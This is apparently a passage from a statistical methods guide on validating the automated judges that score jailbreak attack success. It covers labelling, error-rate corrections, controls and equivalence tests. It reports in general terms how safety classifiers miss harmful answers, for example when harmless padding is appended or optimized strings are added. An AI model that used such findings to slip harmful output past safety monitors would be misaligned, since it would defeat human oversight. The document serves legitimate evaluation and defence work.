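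Under the standard used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, labellers give each answer two scores from 0 to 2. *Legitimization* measures how far the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement* measures how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, an answer breaks the policy if either score is 2. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it counts as harmful. Labellers decode an encoded answer where they reasonably can and score its meaning.

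A separate document contains the rule that turns the scores into a verdict, so a tester can change the threshold and recalculate the success rates without having anyone reread the answers. For example, counting general background information (an enablement score of 1) as harmful would favour attacks that draw out vague answers.

### Hiding the attack and choosing the answers

Labellers who know that an answer came from a supposedly powerful attack may be quicker to see harm in it. Testers can reduce this risk by mixing the attacks in random order, hiding the judge's verdicts, and showing the original request instead of the altered one. But an answer written as a story or in another language still reveals a lot about the attack. Translating all answers before labelling would hide more, but the translation might soften the content, since chat models often soften text when they paraphrase it.

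A random sample of all the answers may contain too few from any one attack. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 answers drawn at random from 32,491, enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. If those 700 had been split evenly across ten attacks, the margin for each attack would have been about 15 points. Some attacks also produce very few flagged answers. Testers should therefore decide how many answers to label for each combination of attack and verdict, choose those answers at random, and record the total number of answers in each combination.

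### When labellers disagree

The two experts in *GuidedBench* agreed with each other on 93.4 per cent of the answers, but each agreed more often with DeepSeek-V3, one of the automated judges (97.1 and 94.9 per cent). *GuidedBench* warns against treating human labels as an absolute gold standard. Mu likewise refers to a judge's "agreement" with people, not its correctness.

Reviewers can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons. When nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, their reliability was 0.88 on the overall verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the component judgments. One reviewer may call an answer harmful because it endorses a crime, and another because it gives instructions.

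Labelling mistakes can make a neutral judge look biased, even if they are equally common for every attack. Suppose a judge is perfect but 5 per cent of the reference labels are wrong, in both directions. With 1,000 answers to each attack, the results would be:

| | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 500 | 100 |
| Harmful answers labelled harmful | 475 | 95 |
| Harmless answers labelled harmful | 25 | 45 |
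| Judge's apparent true positive rate | 475 / 500 = 0.95 | 95 / 140 = 0.68 |

A third of the weak attack's answers that were labelled harmful are in fact harmless. When the judge correctly marks them harmless, it appears to miss a third of the harm. Before concluding that a judge misses more harm from a weak attack, testers should have a second person relabel the apparent misses and some of the answers on which the judge and the first label agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would bias the labels towards the judge.

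Labellers sometimes disagree because the policy is unclear, not because they are careless. A majority vote gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous vote, so testers should also report how often labellers split on each attack. They can then calculate each attack's success rate twice, counting contested answers first as harmful and then as harmless. If fictional framing ranks above translation only when contested stories count as harmful, the ranking depends on the policy, and a better judge would not settle it.

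### What a pooled check can hide

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose a judge by comparing six candidates with human labels. Three experts labelled 200 answers to attacks, with about 95 per cent agreement, and their majority vote became the reference label. The researchers added 100 harmless examples from the XSTest dataset that resemble harmful ones. The six judges are now out of date, but many testers still validate judges this way.

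| Judge | Agreement with labels | False positive rate | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B, which did about as well as GPT-4 and has openly available weights, so others can reproduce the results.

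The percentages imply that 110 of the 300 examples were harmful and 190 harmless. If all 100 XSTest examples were among the harmless ones, only 90 harmless answers came from attacks. HarmBench's classifier made 51 false positives, and the researchers noticed that many were on XSTest examples. Its false positive rate on answers to attacks could therefore be much lower than 26.8 per cent. Llama 3 70B made 22 false positives, so its rate on answers to attacks could be anywhere from 0 to 24 per cent, depending on how many were on XSTest examples.

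The pooled figures also don show how errors differ between attacks. Llama 3 70B missed six of the 110 harmful answers. If four attacks had each supplied a quarter of those answers, all six misses could have been on one attack, giving it a miss rate of 22 per cent and the others zero. Chao and colleagues suggested that their cautious judge might systematically lower success rates across attacks. The ranking of attacks would stay the same if the reduction were uniform, but a pooled check can't show that it is.

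*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) acknowledges that a judge's reliability depends on the outputs an attack produces. But it chose HarmBench's classifier for its accuracy and Cohen's kappa in a small comparison with human labels, and neither measure separates misses from false positives. *MultiBreak* (2026) breaks down a GPT judge's agreement with people by target model. Agreement was especially low on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3, which an overall average would have hidden.

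### Harm among the unflagged answers

Checking only the flagged answers can reveal inflated success rates but not harmful answers that the classifier missed. Chao and colleagues, for example, reserved the right to inspect submitted attacks by hand and mark those with many false positives. Such checks are tempting because flagged answers are fewer and more interesting than the rest.

Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 answers as harmful, and people find that 60 per cent of the flagged answers are harmful. Multiplying the measured success rate (30 per cent) by the judge's precision (60 per cent) gives 18 per cent. The true rate also depends on how many of the 700 unflagged answers, which nobody read, are harmful.

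| | 5% of unflagged answers are harmful | 15% of unflagged answers are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Harmful and unflagged | 35 | 105 |
| True success rate | 21.5% | 28.5% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Rate corrected by precision alone | 18% | 18% |

If the two columns were two attacks, correcting by precision would make them look equally effective. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has labels only for answers that another judge had flagged, so its labels can't reveal such a difference.

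Medical researchers face the same problem when doctors order a definitive examination mainly for patients with a positive test. Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, showed how to correct the test's error rates. Their method estimates the share of sick people in the positive and negative groups separately, then weights each share by the group's total size.

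Applied to the 1,000 answers, the method might work like this:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 300 | 700 |
| Labelled at random | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful among the labelled | 60 | 10 |
| Estimated harmful in total | 180 | 70 |

The estimated success rate is 250 of 1,000, or 25 per cent. The judge's TPR is 180 / 250 = 0.72 and its FPR is 120 / 750 = 0.16. Calculating these rates from the 200 labels without weighting would give 0.86 and 0.31. Both would be too high, because flagged answers make up half of the labels but less than a third of all answers.

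The method assumes that, among answers with the same verdict, people were as likely to check harmful ones as harmless ones. Choosing the most suspicious unflagged answers to check would break this assumption. Having few labels also makes the estimate uncertain. Finding 10 harmful answers among 100 unflagged ones is compatible with a true share of about 5 to 17 per cent, so the success rate could be from about 22 to 30 per cent even if the precision were known exactly.

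### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sometimes a tester already knows the judge's error rates on an attack, perhaps from an earlier study of similar answers. Solving the formula for the measured rate, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, for the true success rate α gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In this invented comparison, the correction reverses the ranking.

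| | Translation | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Corrected with the attack's own error rates | 0.294 | 0.214 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates (0.90 and 0.125) | 0.226 | 0.290 |

Translation is actually ahead by 8 points, but the measured rates show rewriting ahead by 5. Using the average error rates for both attacks keeps the wrong order and widens the false lead to 6.5 points, because dividing by TPR − FPR enlarges any gap in the measured rates, including one that the judge created.

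The same thing happened in Fiedler's comparison of two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates widened a false lead from 12.7 to 33.0 points, when the other model was actually ahead by 4.8. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality did not clearly differ between the two models, but the shared correction still gave a difference of −8.9 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The true difference was 0.3 points.

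The correction is also unstable when TPR is close to FPR. Suppose a judge flags 30 per cent of answers and has a TPR of 0.35 and an FPR of 0.25. The corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.10, or 50 per cent. If the FPR were really 0.28, the corrected rate would be 0.02 / 0.07, or 29 per cent. When the estimated FPR is higher than the share of answers flagged, the formula gives a negative success rate, which testers usually replace with zero.

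### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

A corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the test itself and from the labels used to estimate the two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an approximate variance that covers all three:

variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / m<sub>0</sub> + α² × TPR(1 − TPR) / m<sub>1</sub>] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where p is the measured rate over n answers, m<sub>0</sub> the number of labelled harmless answers and m<sub>1</sub> the number of labelled harmful ones.

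Suppose the tester in the invented comparison had the judge score 400 answers per attack, and estimated the judge's error rates from a separate set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers per attack, all labelled by humans. Translation's corrected lead of 8 points would then have a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5 to +21 points, so these 400 human labels across the two attacks are not enough to tell which attack is stronger. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of further answers, the interval would narrow only to about −2 to +18 points.

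Almost half of the original variance comes from uncertainty about the FPR on rewriting, so labelling more harmless answers to that attack would help most. An approximate rule in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests labelling about 2.6 harmless answers for every harmful one here. Testers don't know in advance which answers are harmful, so they need a small pilot sample and have to use the judge's verdicts to adjust the mix of answers they label.

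Testers should also consider whether correcting the judge's verdicts is better than using the human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, that accuracy must be above about 85 per cent for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to be more precise than a simple average of the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

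### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by TPR − FPR. The tester draws a random sample of an attack's answers, has people label them, and uses the average difference between verdicts and labels to correct the measured rate:

α = measured rate − average of (verdict − label).

Suppose the judge flags 35 per cent of all answers to the rewriting attack. In a random sample of 200 of these answers, the judge flags 70 and human labelers call 43 harmful. The average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels is 27 / 200, or 0.135, so the attack's estimated success rate is 0.35 − 0.135 = 0.215.

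A refined version, PPI++, starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by a weight λ:

α = average label + λ × (measured rate on unlabelled answers − measured rate on labelled answers).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the ordinary version. The best weight shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge does little damage. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the precision of these methods. For the rewriting attack, with 200 random labels and a very large number of automatic verdicts, its formulas give the following margins.

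| Method | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. Chen and colleagues also show that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, the best version of PPI++ is equivalent to estimating the share of harmful answers separately among flagged and unflagged answers and weighting the two shares. This calculation gave 25 per cent for the 1,000 answers, so a tester with labels for both verdicts on every attack needs no more elaborate method to estimate a success rate.

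The basic formulas for prediction-powered inference assume that testers chose which answers to label completely at random. If testers deliberately labelled a larger share of the flagged answers, they have to weight the labels to correct for this.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over subtracting the average difference between verdicts and labels when the labels come from a different set of answers. Suppose the tester has labels only from another system, on which the rewriting attack succeeds half of the time. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20, the judge flags 55 per cent of that system's answers, so the average difference is 0.05. Subtracting this from the new system's measured rate of 0.35 gives 0.30, but the true rate is 0.214. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.214, provided the judge has the same error rates on both systems.

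*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* supports this assumption by noting that testers typically use the same judge and instructions throughout. But Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's error rates can still differ between systems and attacks. Someone testing for neutrality can't assume equal error rates across attacks, because that is the claim under test. Reusing error rates for the same attack on another system is less risky, but some of the new answers still need to be checked.

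These formulas apply to single answers. If an attack gets many attempts per goal, correcting the rate for individual answers does not correct the share of goals achieved. The tester has to sample goals, both those counted as achieved and those counted as failed, and have people check whether any answer to each goal was harmful.

### What to report

Most guidance on reporting judge-scored results concerns comparisons of models, but much of it applies to attacks. Fiedler recommends stating whether the results are corrected and by which method, how many labels the correction used, and whether the compared models shared those labels. He also asks for the judge's TPR and FPR with confidence intervals, and an explanation of what each interval covers. Testers should report all of this separately for each attack, along with the number of flagged and unflagged answers that people checked. If several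 attacks use the same requests, testers should keep the results for each request together when calculating uncertainty.

Testers should compare TPR and FPR directly between attacks, because Youden's index can be the same for two attacks even when these rates differ. Establishing equality requires a margin set in advance, because a confidence interval for the difference can include zero even when the rates are unequal.

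Testers who replace the judge can run the new one on the same human-labelled answers and calculate its error rates without new human work, as long as they keep the weights from the original sampling. If the error rates are high or unequal, Fiedler advises testers to make a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

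## Which controlled tests could support a claim of neutrality?

Human labels show how often a judge errs on each attack's answers, but not why. Two error rates may also look alike only because the samples were small. Controlled tests narrow the possible explanations by changing one thing at a time. An equivalence test then shows whether any remaining difference is small enough to ignore.

### Harmless requests under every attack

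Suppose a tester applies every attack type to the same harmless requests, such as questions about baking bread. The judge flags 2 per cent of the answers to the unaltered requests, 3 per cent after misspelling and 14 per cent after translation. Because the requests were harmless, translation can hardly have produced more harmful answers, so something else about the translated exchanges must be triggering the judge.

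Epidemiologists call such a test a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to state beforehand which bias they expect and in which direction. A tester might predict, for example, that the judge will wrongly flag answers more often when they are written as program code.

JailbreakBench supplies suitable requests because it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) gave a chat model 50 of the harmless requests and measured the share of its answers that a classifier flagged. A test of neutrality would also need to apply each attack to the same requests, and to use more than 50 of them, because a classifier that flags none of 50 answers could still have a false positive rate as high as 7 per cent.

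Failing this control is more informative than passing it, because a judge could pass and still err unequally across attack types on harmless answers to harmful requests. Those answers include refusals, half-answers and repetitions of the request, which seldom occur when the request is about bread. *Negative controls* also warns that a result near zero can come from biases that cancel out. For instance, a story format might lower a judge's scores while a violent plot raises them.

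Testers could apply the same control to Prompt Guard 2 by adding Li and colleagues' extra statement to harmless inputs and checking whether the classifier was reacting to the statement alone.

### Known harmful content in every output style

An attack can look weak because the judge fails to flag harmful answers in the form that the attack produces. Restyled harmful answers with confirmed labels, like those of Eiras and colleagues, can serve as a positive control for this error, because the judge should flag all of them.

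The rewritten answers should match real ones in length as well as style. As Eiras and colleagues appended more harmless text to harmful answers, the share that HarmBench's classifier missed rose from 12 to 94 per cent.

Harmful test material is harder to produce automatically than harmless material. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organization RAND that uses language models to write controls for judges. For a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, people had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to break the rules but only 2 of the 16 meant to comply, mainly because GPT-4o, which wrote them, has safety training.

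Testers can also use known harmful content to identify a judge that is neutral but useless because it calls everything harmless. They can add a deliberately faulty judge, such as one that passes every story. If that judge is also found neutral, the test is too weak to support any claim.

### Repeated inputs

A test of restyled answers also needs exact copies of the originals, as a baseline for ordinary variation. Dev and colleagues tested four judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On answers from HarmBench, the judges gave the expected label to 68 per cent of exact copies and to an average of 50 to 62 per cent of copies with extra spaces, blank lines or indents. Most of the errors on the reformatted copies would therefore probably have happened without the reformatting. The researchers started from only ten answers per test, so the remaining difference may be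 due to chance.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) found that when judges were asked again or challenged, their verdicts changed far more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This pattern does not by itself show a bias. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time and reverses a random tenth of its verdicts, then out of every 100 verdicts, on average eight will change from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

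### Different cutoffs

A judge that gives scores may have equal error rates at one cutoff and unequal ones at another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows how abruptly error rates can change with the cutoff. On Llama 2, MTK, a detector that screens requests using signals inside the chat model, had an AUROC of 0.942 for an attack that adds an optimized string. At a cutoff that flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless requests, MTK caught 11 per cent of the attack's requests. At a slightly lower cutoff, which flagged 7.6 per cent of harmless requests, it caught them all.

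They also ran the same 850 harmful requests with and without such strings, which isolates the strings' effect. On Llama 3, MTK detected 97 per cent of the requests without the strings and fewer than 1 per cent of those with them.

Cutoffs may not carry over to new texts either. The researchers set MTK's cutoffs to flag 5 per cent of harmless requests from a curated collection, but these cutoffs flagged 12 to 27 per cent of harmless requests from real users, depending on the chat model. Anyone who claims a judge is neutral should therefore report both error rates for each attack over the range of cutoffs that people might use. The harmless answers in the test should resemble those the judge will score.

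### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 7 of 100 harmless answers to one attack and 15 of 100 to another. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant by the usual rule, but the data are compatible with anything from no difference to one of about 17 points. Equal rates are the test's default assumption, and rejecting it requires strong evidence, so a small study will often miss a real difference.

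Regulators faced the same problem with generic drugs, whose makers have to show that a copy delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) examined the standard method of the time, which accepted two products as equivalent if a study found no significant difference and had an estimated 80 per cent chance of detecting an important one. Under this rule, a study could fail because its measurements were more precise. In one example, where differences of up to 20 units were acceptable, an observed difference of 10 passed with a standard error of 6 but failed with a standard error of 2.

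The method he recommends reverses the starting assumption. The tester fixes a margin δ in advance and assumes that the true difference D lies outside it. Two one-sided tests, usually at the 5 per cent level, then have to reject both

D ≤ −δ and D ≥ δ.

This amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. If it does not, the tester has failed to show equivalence but has not shown that the rates differ by more than δ.

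A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If a judge flags 10 per cent of 10,000 harmless answers to one attack and 11 per cent of 10,000 to another, the interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points. It excludes zero but lies well inside a margin of 5 points.

### How many answers does the test need?

Take two attacks on which a judge has a false positive rate of 10 per cent, and a margin of 5 points. With 100 harmless answers per attack, the standard error of the difference is

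√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.042,

and the 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 times as far in each direction, or about 7 points. Even if the judge flags exactly ten answers to each attack, the interval runs from −7 to +7 and the test does not show equivalence.

If the true rates are equal, the number of harmless answers per attack that gives an 80 per cent chance of success is approximately

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²,

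where p is the false positive rate. The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent level of each test, and the 1.282 limits the chance of failing on either side to 10 per cent. With p = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, n is 617.

| Situation | Harmless answers per attack |
|---|---|
| True rates both 10%, margin 5 points | 617 |
| True rates 10% and 12%, margin 5 points | about 1,340 |
| True rates both 10%, margin 2.5 points | about 2,470 |
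| True rates both 10%, margin 5 points, same requests under both attacks | about 275 |

The last row assumes that 60 per cent of the false positives under one attack occur on the same requests as under the other. The precision then depends only on the requests whose verdicts differ. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two image classifiers on the same medical images, gives the standard error for such paired results as

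√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

where b and c count the cases that only one of the two classifiers got right. For attacks, b and c would be the requests that led to a false positive under only one attack. This works well with harmless requests. With harmful requests, the tester can use only those that got a harmless answer under both attacks, which may not be typical.

If the error rate varies each time someone runs the attack, collecting more answers from one run does not remove that uncertainty. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) separates variation between training runs from variation between test items, and the same reasoning applies to attacks that search at random. Suppose the false positive rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per attack, the interval would still extend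 7 points either way, however many answers the tester collected. The tester would need about seven runs per attack, and somewhat more to estimate the variation itself.

Knopov and Shvai began with an earlier comparison of two training methods that had failed to show equivalence. The methods' AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but each method had been run only twice. They calculated that this design had about a 3 per cent chance of showing equivalence, and that an 80 per cent chance would have required 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

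### Choosing the margin

Schuirmann leaves the choice of equivalence margin to experts in medicine and drug formulation rather than to the statistician. In a comparison of attacks, the margin should be based on the smallest error that would change what someone concludes or does.

Suppose a tester calls one attack stronger only if its measured success rate is at least 8 points higher, and sampling error could account for 3 of those points. Any false lead created by the judge must then be smaller than 5 points. It will be if the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate each differ by less than 5 points between the attacks, because the false lead between two equally effective attacks is a weighted average of those two differences.

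The true and false positive rates can have different margins. If both attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time, a 20-point difference in the true positive rate shifts the comparison by 1 point, and a 4-point difference in the false positive rate shifts it by 3.8 points. The combined shift of 4.8 points is within the 5-point limit. The wider margin for true positives greatly reduces the number of answers a tester must collect. With a true positive rate of 90 per cent, a 5-point margin requires 617 harmful answers per attack, which means collecting about 12,300 answers for each. A 20-point margin requires about 40 harmful answers per attack, or roughly 800 collected for each.

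A release decision may require a narrower margin. If a company will delay a model when any attack's measured success rate exceeds 5 per cent, and earlier rates were all near 3 per cent, about 2 extra percentage points of false positives could cause a delay. If the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless answers, a test with a 2-point margin requires about 840 harmless answers per attack.

When readers have different decisions to make, a tester can instead report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of experiment. For two attacks, this margin is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. It is 7 points in the example with 100 answers per attack and no observed difference. Each reader can compare it with their own limit, but a tester who picks a margin after seeing the result can't present it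 as one fixed in advance.

### Attacks, models and tasks left out of the design

An equivalence test supports conclusions only about the attacks it includes. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that their confidence intervals reflect the limited number of prompts from each known attack, not the uncertainty about new attacks. To learn about new attacks, testers have to set aside some attack types while they choose the judge, its instructions and its cutoff, and use those attack types only in the final test.

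An adjustment that improves detection of one attack can worsen detection of others. MTK compares each request with a bank of harmless and harmful examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful examples with ones resembling the optimized-string attack, detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, but average detection of the other eleven attack types fell from 79 to 73 per cent. On Mistral, a similar change lowered that average from 47 to 10 per cent and did not improve detection of the targeted attack. A judge tuned on a few attacks might similarly become less neutral on the rest.

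A few passes on unseen attack types are weak evidence. If the judge passes on five randomly chosen types, it could still fail on up to 45 per cent of all types, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than a tenth would take 29 passes in a row. These figures are optimistic because real attackers don't choose types at random.

Target models and tasks need the same treatment. Of the four judges Dev and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least in accuracy across the controls on HarmBench but most on student essays. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse. Some of this may be chance, given the tiny samples, but it is a reason not to assume that a judge validated on one task is reliable on another. Knopov and Shvai likewise note that adding items from one benchmark cannot show whether a result holds on others.

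### Cost and multiple comparisons

The figures of Dev and colleagues imply that running the judge on all their HarmBench tests cost about $2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11 cents with Llama 4 Maverick. Human labels cost far more. Testing five attacks with 617 harmful and 617 harmless answers each requires 6,170 labels, or about 200 hours of work at two minutes per label. Repeating this for three target models and four topics would require about 74,000 labels. Most testers will have to limit their claim to fewer attacks, models or topics, or accept a wider margin.

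Five attacks also form ten pairs, so comparing both error rates takes 20 equivalence tests. If the judge must pass all of them, the tester needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a judge whose true error rates differ by more than the margin on any pair has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that pair's test. But if a perfectly neutral judge had an 80 per cent chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would pass all 20 only 1 per cent of the time. Raising its chance on each test to 99 per cent keeps the overall chance at 80 per cent or more, but increases the requirement from 617 to about 1,280 answers of each kind per attack.

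Testers need a correction if they report only the pairs that passed. They also need one if they search 20 significance tests at the 5% level for signs of bias, because about one will be significant by chance even if the judge is neutral.

### Judges that change after validation

Companies update the models they serve, so a judge may change after someone has validated it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes four successive versions of the MiniMax-M2 model among the judges it evaluates, and examines their accuracy, biases and shared errors separately. It also records what happens when software cannot read a judge's verdict. This matters for neutrality because, if encoded answers cause more unreadable verdicts, counting those verdicts as "harmless" lowers the measured success of encoding attacks.

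Testers should record the judge's version, instructions and cutoff. When any of these changes, they should use the stored labelled answers to repeat the comparison between attacks. Checking only that the judge's new false positive rates are close to its old ones is not enough, because the tolerances add up. If the rates for two attacks were within 5 points of each other, and each has since moved by up to 5 points, they could now be 15 points apart.

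When the target model changes, testers also need a fresh labelled sample, because they can't use old answers to find problems with new kinds of answer. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes an equivalence test of whether a classifier performs about as well on new data as on its original test data. To check neutrality, a tester would need to apply this kind of test to both error rates for each attack, not to overall accuracy.

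### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts are repeatable | Repeated scoring of identical answers from each attack, with few changed verdicts |
| An attack does not cause extra false positives on harmless requests | The same harmless requests with and without the attack, and false positive rates within a margin fixed in advance |
| The judge recognizes harm equally well in two output styles | The same harmful content in both styles, labels confirmed by people, and true positive rates within the margin |
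| The result does not depend on one cutoff | Both error rates for each attack over the range of cutoffs in use |
| The judge is neutral between two attacks on one target model and task | Human labels for flagged and unflagged answers to both attacks, with both error rates within their margins |
| That neutrality extends to another target model or task | The same test on newly labelled answers from that model or task |
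| The judge is neutral across the tested attacks | Both error rates within their margins for every pair of attacks, on every target model and task that the claim covers |
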